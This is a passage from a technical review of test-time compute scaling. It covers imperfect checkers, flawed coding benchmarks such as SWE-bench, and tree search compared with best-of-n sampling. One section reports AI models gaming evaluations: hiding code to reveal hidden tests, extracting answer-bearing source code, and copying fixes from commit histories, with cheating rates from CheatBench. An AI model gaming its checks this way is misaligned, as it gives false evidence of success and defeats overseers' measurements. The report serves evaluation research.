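This expression doesn't depend on the number of samples. If the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is correct 83% of the time when $p=0.2$ (0.2 out of 0.24) and 29% of the time when $p=0.02$ (0.02 out of 0.069).

More attempts only make it likelier that the checker accepts something. Writing $s$ for the denominator, the probability of returning a correct answer after $N$ attempts is the ratio above times $1-(1-s)^N$, a formula that Iyengar extends to several generators. For $p=0.02$:

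| Attempts | Coverage | Something is accepted | The returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 51% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% | 28% |
| 200 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 29% |

A small false-positive rate has little effect when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most $Nf$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $f$ is the checker's false-positive rate. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, false positives lower the success rate over 50 attempts by at most 5 percentage points. The same checker may be inadequate for 10,000 attempts.

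### HumanEval and MBPP with fuller tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, with the original unit tests as the checker. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which accepted programs were correct.

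Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suites. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts with the original tests could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level. In one typical false positive, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

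They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and returning no program scored 0. When an accepted wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

A single problem has no such peak. The expected value of an accepted answer is the same at every attempt, so the best choice is either to keep sampling until the checker accepts an answer or not to sample at all. The peak comes from mixing easy and hard problems. Suppose, for example, that half the problems have $p=0.2$ and half have $p=0.02$, with the 5% checker and a loss of 1 point per wrong answer. The average reward is 0.07 with one attempt, peaks at 0.21 with nine, and falls to 0.12 with unlimited attempts. By the tenth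 attempt, the checker has accepted an answer to most of the easy problems. The remaining problems are mainly hard ones, on which the checker is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues found the same kind of split in their tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the best number of attempts is often below ten depends on the penalty. With no penalty, more attempts never reduced the number of correct programs. The best number was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command models when the penalty was small, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

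The ceiling is a mathematical fact, but its height in these experiments depends as much on the tests as on the generators. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. Some of the programs counted as wrong are also debatable, because the task descriptions often don't specify how to handle unusual input such as an empty list. Both test sets contain short exercises with human-written tests, whereas a system in use would often have to write its own tests.

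### A later reanalysis

Stroebl and colleagues mainly compare models by the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar reports replicating the link between a model's ability and its false positives, but he measures the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, which rises with ability. On HumanEval, this share goes from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with ability across 17 models is 0.97.

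A larger share of the strong model's wrong programs can pass the checker even though its accepted programs are more likely to be correct. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85% (invented figures). With the false-positive rates Iyengar measured, an accepted program is then correct 88% of the time for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model's errors are probably subtler and harder for a short test suite to detect, but it makes far fewer of them. Someone who switches to a better generator therefore can't assume the checker's old error rate still applies.

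For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reused the samples and test results that Stroebl and colleagues had published, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. His new evidence comes from CodeContests, where he ran 80,403 programs and found the same ordering across three models.

### Raising the ceiling

Better tests can raise the maximum accuracy of repeated sampling, which drawing more samples can't do. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for valid inputs on which candidate programs produce different outputs. In one example, two programs had passed a benchmark's tests, but a new input showed that one was wrong.

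Additional tests help only if they catch errors that earlier tests missed. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks that contain a false premise. A model writes the tests used to choose among 64 candidates. If the model accepts the premise, all its tests build on the same mistake. Using more than five tests did not systematically reduce this kind of failure. In one MBPP setting, the failure rate fell by at most about three percentage points.

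Answer keys for mathematics have a similar weakness, as the ProcessBench annotations showed. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading as the number of samples grew. Accuracy generally rose under both, but the gap persisted at every sample size. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### Checkers that reject correct work

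If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some correct ones only increases the number of attempts needed, roughly doubling it if the checker rejects half of them. If the checker also accepts some wrong answers, rejecting correct ones lowers the ceiling as well. In the earlier example with $p=0.2$, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers it from 83% to 71%.

Checkers can reject correct solutions for trivial reasons. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard GSM8K grader that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number and marks correct solutions with other wording as wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had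 tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, which gives an unreliable program more chances to pass by luck.

Stroebl and colleagues considered it unclear whether a checker ever rejects *every* correct solution to a problem in practice. An audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that something close to this happens. The benchmark is a set of 500 GitHub issues that engineers screened for faulty tests in 2024. OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another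 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

The audit chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4%, about 82 problems, doesn't apply to the whole set. Those 82 are 16% of the 500. A model can pass such tests by guessing the hidden requirement or by remembering it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for at least some tasks. Repeated sampling therefore partly measures how often the model recalls the original fix.

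None of the 175 submitted systems had solved any of the same 26 issues, out of 500. Iyengar interprets this as evidence that different systems share blind spots, but the audit raises the possibility that some of those issues have tests that hardly any correct fix can pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation within months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. Nobody reviewed the remaining 445 in the same depth. Many tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the flaw the engineers named most often was that the tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

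Frontier models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 27.4% of the tasks are broken, which is the lower estimate, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the whole set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

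### Generators that exploit the checker

A model that can run commands may find the answer, for example in the commit history, or interfere with the grading, and the checker then accepts work that doesn't solve the task. This differs from the HumanEval errors, where a program passed because the tests happened to miss its bug.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR counted as cheating any behavior that exploited bugs in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source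 code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, but it notes that the prompts can also affect the rate.

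Repeated sampling would make the problem worse, although METR was not running a search. If 1% of attempts exploit the tests, 100 attempts include at least one exploit 63% of the time. If only 0.1% of attempts solve the task properly, about 10 of every 11 accepted attempts are exploits.

The rate of cheating varies widely between models. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, put the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 75% or more for Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. A checker's false-positive rate can therefore change greatly with the generator, or even with the prompt.

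### Checking part of an answer

For many tasks, no program can judge a whole answer. In one of METR's November 2026 evaluations, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Only the staff judged the designs, and staff review is too slow and expensive for thousands of samples.

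When individual claims within an answer can be checked, *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to choose among a fixed pool of candidates. For example, if some candidates call a medical scan a CT scan and others call it an MRI, one check of the scan type can support one group and count against the other. A claim that all the leading candidates share isn't worth checking, because the result can't change which one wins. The system therefore uses its limited budget on the checks most likely to change its choice.

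In an ideal case, checking individual claims takes much less work than testing whole candidates. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the correct one, whereas testing candidates one at a time would take about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

The measured gains were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 candidates per question on four sets of medical image questions. Their method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero on two of the sets. Many of the checks were judgments by a larger vision-language model, and most of its verdicts on single claims were barely better than chance at separating correct candidates from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of each type of check on the same questions they used to evaluate the method, which tends to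 inflate the result. Coverage also limited the gains. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, and the pool contained no correct candidate for 706 of them.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proofs are the most favorable case for repeated sampling. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. For a given formal statement, $f$ is then practically zero, provided that the system also rejects proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for missing steps. This removes the ceiling, so coverage translates directly into solved problems, however many attempts each proof takes. Stroebl and colleagues therefore class proof checkers as oracles. Systems that train on the results of proof search also depend on the checker rejecting invalid proofs.

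The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. "There are two different natural numbers whose difference is 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but a direct translation into Lean is true and has a one-line proof. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. If the statement is fixed in advance, such an error affects every proof the generator writes, and more sampling can't correct it.

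Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into Lean so that a proof checker can judge the answers. If a model writes a new translation on each attempt, translation errors limit accuracy however many attempts it makes. Suppose 90% of translations are faithful and the model proves 1% of them, while the other 10% are accidentally trivial and it proves half of those. Proofs of faithful translations then make up 0.9% of all attempts and proofs of trivial ones 5%, so only about 15% of accepted proofs answer the original question. The proof checker makes no errors, but accepting any statement that can be proved favors translations that made the problem too easy. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, although the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

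## Comparisons of tree search and best-of-n at equal cost

Most reasoning has no proof checker, so a learned evaluator has to rank finished solutions, as in best-of-n, or guide the search, as in tree search. Comparisons should give both methods the same amount of computation to show which produces more correct answers, but several of the best-known ones don't.

### What to count

Tree search discards many of the steps it generates. Suppose a solution takes ten steps of 50 tokens, and a search samples eight versions of every step and keeps one. The search generates 4,000 tokens to produce one solution, while best-of-8 produces eight solutions with the same number of tokens. Counting only finished solutions would mean comparing the search with a single sample, which would make the search look far more efficient than it is.

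*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) defines "sample size" as the number of finished paths, but its beam search samples eight candidates for every path it keeps. At any given sample size, the search therefore generates about eight times as much text as independent sampling.

Counting only the tokens in final solutions can understate how much compute tree search uses. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), MCTS generated 894 million tokens, of which 7 million ended up in its final solutions. Best-of-8 generated 82 million, all in complete solutions. MCTS therefore generated about eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8, although its final solutions contained only about a twelfth as many.

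Evaluator calls use compute beyond that spent on generation. With 64 candidates of ten steps each, best-of-n calls the evaluator 64 times and beam search calls it 640 times. If the evaluator stores its computation for earlier steps, it still reads each token only once, but if it rereads the whole prefix at every call, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps per path instead of 10.

Tree search also saves some work, because branches with a common prefix can share stored computation, but it must wait for scores before continuing. Hariri and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate figures for resources that have no common unit, such as tokens, evaluator calls and waiting time.

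### Three search methods with one evaluator

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024), the usual reference point, compares best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search on MATH-500, with PaLM 2-S\* as the generator. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited it, probably because those labels describe GPT-4's solutions rather than PaLM's. They switched to labels from PaLM's own rollouts. All three methods chose the final answer by a score-weighted vote, so "best-of-n" here doesn't mean taking the single top-scoring solution.

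One unit of budget was one sampled solution, not counting evaluator calls, and the largest budget was 256 units. A three-step lookahead used four units per beam, so it could follow only 64 beams at that budget.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worst at equal cost. The results also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the generator solved each question in 2,048 samples. They split the questions into five equal groups:

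- On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, and best-of-n did not.
- On the next two, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest, no method made much progress.

They interpret the decline on easy questions as exploitation of the PRM. Search found some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others that were only one or two steps long. The decline is good evidence for this explanation, since the same algorithm did worse with more computation. Lookahead's poor results are harder to interpret, because lookahead optimizes the PRM's score more strongly but also has fewer beams at the same budget.

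Since the best method varied with difficulty, Snell and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a method for each difficulty group and tested those choices on the other half. With 16 solutions per question, this adaptive strategy nearly matched best-of-n with 64. However, the 16 solutions don't include the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty, which is 128 times as many. A version that estimates difficulty from PRM scores needs no answer key, but it uses the same 2,048 samples. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and call for ways to estimate difficulty with less compute.

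### A broader test with a newer model

Cinquin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM released for it on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiads. The table shows each method's average accuracy across the sets and the total text it generated.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
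| Best of 6 next steps, one path | 71.6% | 56 |
| Best of 20 next steps, one path | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so better selection among them could have added seven points without tree search.

The differences between best-of-8 and the two main tree methods, beam search and MCTS, were not statistically significant, even though the tree methods used far more computation. Best-of-n could have drawn about 20 candidates with the number of tokens beam search used, and 87 with the number MCTS used. Greedy best-first search did badly partly because it reached a finished solution only 53% of the time.

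One test set pulls down the average for MCTS. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, MCTS scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. No other set shows so large a gap, which suggests a technical fault. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS also solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, compared with 9 for best-of-8. That would fit Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps most on harder problems, but 60 problems are too few to establish it, and MCTS used eleven times as much compute.

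### More samples or a larger model

The computation for a tree or a large pool could also go into a bigger generator. Snell and colleagues estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes $6ND_{\text{train}}$ operations, and that generating $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens with it takes $2ND_{\text{use}}$. A model $M$ times as large multiplies both. If a developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on extra samples, it can generate

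$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

times as much text for the same total.

The paper compares the small model with one about 14 times as large. The formula then gives the following allowances for three levels of use.

| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens | Small-model samples per large-model answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, or when its expected use was light. The larger one did better on hard questions and under heavy use. A popular model is under heavy use, so running it already takes more compute than training it did, and every extra sample adds to that total.

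The comparison gives the larger model only one greedy answer per question, although it could also generate several answers to choose from. It also doesn't count the PRM calls or the samples used to measure difficulty, and both omissions favor the small model.

### How accurate an evaluator must be to steer

Chen, White and colleagues (*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, 2024) controlled the evaluator's accuracy by simulating an evaluator that had access to the right answer but reversed its score with a chosen probability. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two test sets, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. A step was one clause of a query or one line of a program.

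The study compares tree search with re-ranking (another name for best-of-n) and with repeated correction of a complete program. At accuracies of 80% or below, tree search did consistently worse than the other two. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to outperform them.

The tree search was probably sensitive to evaluator errors because it completed each partial program several times and gave the step the highest score among those completions, not the average. If an evaluator wrongly approves 20% of bad programs, the chance of at least one false approval is 67% among five bad programs and 89% among ten. With averaging, the threshold might be lower than 90%.

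Even the lead above 90% wasn't measured at equal compute, because tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long per problem as the other methods. In that time, re-ranking could have generated and scored roughly 50 to 100 programs instead of five.

With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 29.3% of the Bird problems and repeated correction solved 32.7%, a difference that was not significant. In about half of the cases where only correction succeeded, tree search had chosen the wrong branch among several with equal scores. Early in a search, every completion may be wrong and score zero. Even a perfect evaluator of finished programs then can't help choose which unfinished program to extend.

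Chen and colleagues also measured how often real language models scored a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 62.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Only GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K passed 90% accuracy as an evaluator. The models date from 2023, and current ones would presumably do better. Giving the evaluators feedback from the environment raised their accuracy by up to 30.2 points on database queries and 8.4 points on mathematics. Even with this feedback, tree search produced negligible gains over re-ranking.

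The main reason to expect more from search when a model acts in an environment is that the evaluator can judge real results instead of a plan, as in LATS. Hariri and colleagues cite the web-agent search of Koh and colleagues as an example of best-first search with a learned value function. But exploring a branch in web-agent search takes real actions, and going back may mean repeating earlier ones.

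### Scores for early steps

For mathematics, a PRM has to score a partial solution without such feedback. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Scores were also less reliable on problem sets outside the PRM's training data. Beam search has to prune using the weaker early scores. The MCTS version in this study backed up only the scores of finished solutions, which may explain why it ranked highest among the tree methods.

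Cinquin and colleagues also tried to make the search itself more efficient. Their method treats the number of versions to sample at each step as a stopping problem. If the best PRM score so far is $m$ and another sample costs $c$, sampling again is worthwhile as long as

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,f-m)\big]>c,$$

where $f$ is the score of the next sample. If scores were uniform between 0 and 1, the left side would be $(1-m)^2/2$. With $c=0.05$, the search would then accept the first step that scored above 0.68. Real scores aren't uniform, so the method estimates their distribution from the samples it has already drawn.

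At that cost, it reached 70.5% accuracy and generated 90 million tokens. This is the closest the study comes to an equal-cost comparison, and best-of-8 was better by a statistically significant 2.2 points. A single-path search also did no better when it chose from 20 versions of each step instead of six. The search evidently found higher-scoring steps, but they did not lead to more correct answers.

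### Correct paths lost to pruning

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search* shows how often pruning removes the right path. It measures coverage, not the accuracy of a selected answer. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the evaluators were a value function trained on final answers and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

Beam search led when there were few finished paths but fell behind independent sampling as the number grew. On GSM8K with the PRM, beam search was more than 20 points ahead with one path, had fallen behind by the time there were 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH with the value function, independent sampling caught up at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath on each level of MATH. Positive numbers mean search had higher coverage.

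| Level | Value function, 1 path | Value function, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Tree search generated about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of paths, so the table exaggerates its lead with few paths and understates its deficit with many. For a fair comparison, one searched path should be compared with best-of-8, which the table does not include. At 32 paths, independent sampling won with roughly an eighth of the tokens.

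To find the cause, Fei Yu and colleagues sampled several completions of each prefix in the failed searches and counted a prefix as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K and MATH, the generator produced valid prefixes at every step, but at some step the evaluator discarded all of them. As with hard rollout labels, one lucky completion makes a flawed prefix count as valid, so this share is probably an overestimate.

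They then replaced the strict ranking with a random draw that favored higher-scoring prefixes. The search kept 8 of 64 prefixes at each step. On MATH, a draw at temperature 10 retained at least one valid prefix 6.1 percentage points more often than the strict ranking did. For scores between 0 and 1, that temperature makes the top candidate at most 11% likelier to be drawn than the bottom one, so the scores barely affected the choice. Part of the improvement may come from variety, since eight random prefixes are less alike than the eight with the highest scores. The experiment measured whether valid prefixes survived each step, not whether the final answer was correct.

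### Cases where guided search did better

The strongest evidence for tree search comes from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained an evaluator for the generator it guided. The study used small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Because long chains of thought have no obvious steps, the search extends them in blocks of 4,096 tokens.

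To train the value function, the researchers cut existing chains at random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter generator finish them. The function learned to predict whether the result would be correct, incorrect or too long to finish. This method needed no step labels and produced 2.5 million examples from about 45,000 problems.

The search samples two continuations of each surviving chain, keeps the better half and finishes with a score-weighted vote. At large budgets, it runs several smaller trees side by side, which keeps the final candidates more varied. The table shows accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, with a budget of 256 responses per problem. (The abstract gives this budget as 64, but the results table gives 256.)

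| Evaluator | Weighted vote | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value function, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Plain majority voting scored 39.7%. The new value function added six points, 3.5 from better weights in the vote and 2.5 from the search. The search gain is equivalent to solving three more problems, which is suggestive but not conclusive because each figure has a reported spread of 1.0 to 1.4 points. A control that chose blocks at random and kept the same final vote provides stronger evidence, since choosing by value was more accurate at every budget tested. With the other two evaluators, the same search added almost nothing.

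When the researchers returned the highest-scoring response instead of taking a weighted vote, the search no longer improved accuracy.

For larger generators, the published results compare search only with majority voting. With the 7-billion-parameter model, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with search (59.6%) than with majority voting (67.0%). Kaiwen Wang and colleagues suggest that this model's chains may be too different from those the value function learned from.

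The paper seems to underestimate the compute used for guidance. It puts this at far below 1% of the compute used for generation, because the search uses only one score per block, but the value function has to process all of a block's tokens to score its end. By Snell and colleagues' rule of two operations per parameter per token, a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator does about as much arithmetic as a generator of the same size, although it can read tokens in parallel and finish much sooner. The comparison with weighted voting is still fair, because weighted voting also has to score all the text. But majority voting needs no evaluator, so it could have sampled nearly twice as many responses with the same arithmetic.

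A single answer from the larger, 32-billion-parameter distilled model was also more accurate: it was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for 256 guided responses from the smallest model. If the responses are of similar length, generating the 256 takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as generating the one. However, the small model fits on smaller hardware and can generate its responses in parallel.

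### Spending fewer evaluator calls

Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, treats evaluator calls as the scarce resource. The generator proposes each step in a fixed format, as an operation with its arguments. A program rejects proposals that don't parse, use undefined symbols or contradict known constraints. A small learned model ranks the rest, and a PRM checks only the most promising, with the number of checks varying by step.

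With Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, the full method solved 55.2% of problems with an average of 44.8 evaluator calls. Beam search solved 51.8%, majority voting 44.6% and best-of-64 42.4%, each listed at 64 calls. The full method therefore used 30% fewer calls, not 44% fewer as the abstract states.

| Version | Evaluator calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Reject invalid steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
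| Also rank the remaining steps by estimated distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Accuracy rose as the number of checks fell, which is plausible if the program and the ranking remove bad steps that the PRM would have accepted. But the call counts are hard to interpret. Majority voting uses no evaluator, yet the table lists it at 64 calls. Beam search normally needs a score for every prefix at every step, so 64 calls in total would be surprisingly few. The counts also leave out the compute used to embed and rank every proposal. If the evaluator is a PRM that only reads the text, generation may well take more compute than evaluation, so saving calls would matter less than with slow external tools or written critiques.

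### One longer chain

A system can also use its compute budget on a single chain of reasoning that the model repeatedly checks and revises. Hariri and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of test-time scaling. It needs little coordination, but the model has to detect early mistakes with no competing branch to fall back on.

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S\* to revise its answers, using examples with up to four wrong solutions followed by a correct one. With the same number of solutions, successive revisions did slightly better than independent samples. A single chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones benefited most from several separate chains. With the best number and length of chains for each difficulty level, 64 solutions did better than 256 independent samples, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty. The model turned about 38% of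 its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so it still needed an evaluator or a vote to choose among the versions.

For reasoning models, which revise their work within the chain of thought, the comparison also depends on the token limit. In experiments by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues, up to half of the smallest model's responses without search hit the limit before finishing. Search shortened the average response from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens. Because the value function was trained to count unfinished responses as failures, some of the gain may come from choosing chains that finish in time. A higher limit might have helped the responses without search just as much, but the main comparisons keep the limit fixed.

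An exact match in tokens isn't always possible. Matching 256 guided responses would take one chain of about 2.9 million tokens, far more than a reasoning model can use. Matching four would take about 45,000 tokens, which is a realistic experiment. It remains uncertain whether tree search adds anything for a current reasoning model that could use the same tokens for a longer chain. Qu's 2026 results don't answer this either, because Llama 3.2 1B is not a reasoning model.

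### Why the results disagree

Snell and colleagues found search most useful on fairly hard problems, while Fei Yu and colleagues found that it generally fell further behind as problems got harder. Different measures of success can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a generator solves a hard problem 5% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Coverage, the chance that at least one solution is correct, is 81% for 32 independent solutions, but a vote over them almost never selects the correct answer. Suppose a search finds a good early step in 60% of runs, after which most of its final solutions are correct, and discards every good step in the other 40%. Its coverage is only 60%, but a vote over its solutions is also right about 60% of the time.

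Independent sampling would be the better choice for this problem if a reliable checker were available, and the search would be better with only a vote or a weak evaluator. On an easy problem, where the generator is right 90% of the time, a vote over independent solutions hardly ever fails, and a search can only lower accuracy, by discarding good steps.

The number of selections also differs greatly between studies. Selection compounds across steps, so a search over many short steps can optimize strongly against its evaluator. But a guided response of 11,219 tokens contains fewer than three full blocks. Keeping half of the candidates three times multiplies a path's share by at most eight, which gives the search much less opportunity to exploit the evaluator's errors.

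In the value-guided experiments, which tested block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, 4,096 worked best at all three budgets, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. At 16 tokens, the search would make about 700 selections per response. Such short blocks also contain little evidence about which continuation is better, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from selecting often and how much from selecting on poor information.

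## Search in training and in released systems

A system that has found a good reasoning path by search can also train its generator on that path, which makes the generator more likely to solve similar problems without a search. Wei and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that an evaluator's score affects one problem when it is used to guide a search, but affects every later answer when it is used in training, because training changes the weights.

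### The training loop

AlphaZero became strong at chess and Go by repeating one cycle. Its search chose better moves than the network did alone, the network learned to copy those moves, and the next search started from a stronger network. Feng and colleagues adapted the cycle to language models in a system called TS-LLM:

1. Run a tree search on every training problem with the current generator and evaluators, and store all the finished paths.
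2. Fine-tune the generator on the paths that reached the correct answer.
3. Retrain the evaluators on all the paths, correct and incorrect, with the known answers as labels.
4. Start again with the new models.

The evaluators guide the search in step 1, but the generator trains only on paths whose final answers match the answer key. If an evaluator overrates a path with a wrong answer, the search wastes some computation, but the generator doesn't train on that path. When the system answers users' questions, it has no answer key to check against, so the same error may lead it to return a wrong answer.

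In a cycle of search and training, a problem that is never solved provides nothing to train on. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, while 16 independent attempts include at least one correct path 56% of the time. Tree search is worth the compute in training only if it finds correct paths that independent sampling would miss, or finds better correct paths.

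Feng and colleagues tested one pass of the cycle on GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model as the generator. Its accuracy without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. The table shows accuracy with search for each combination of old and new models.

| Generator | Evaluators | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 51.9% |
| Old | New | 53.2% |
| New | Old | 54.1% |
| New | New | 56.5% |

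Both halves of the cycle seem to help, but using a tree to collect the training solutions made no measurable difference to what the generator learned. When Feng and colleagues instead trained it on correct solutions from 100 independent samples per problem, it reached 47.5% without search, and the standard error with about 1,300 test questions is 1.4 points. Tree search did better on their other task, writing text that a reward model prefers. One pass of training on its outputs raised the average reward from 0.39 to 1.87, compared with 1.16 for training on the best independent samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning with many updates reached 2.53.

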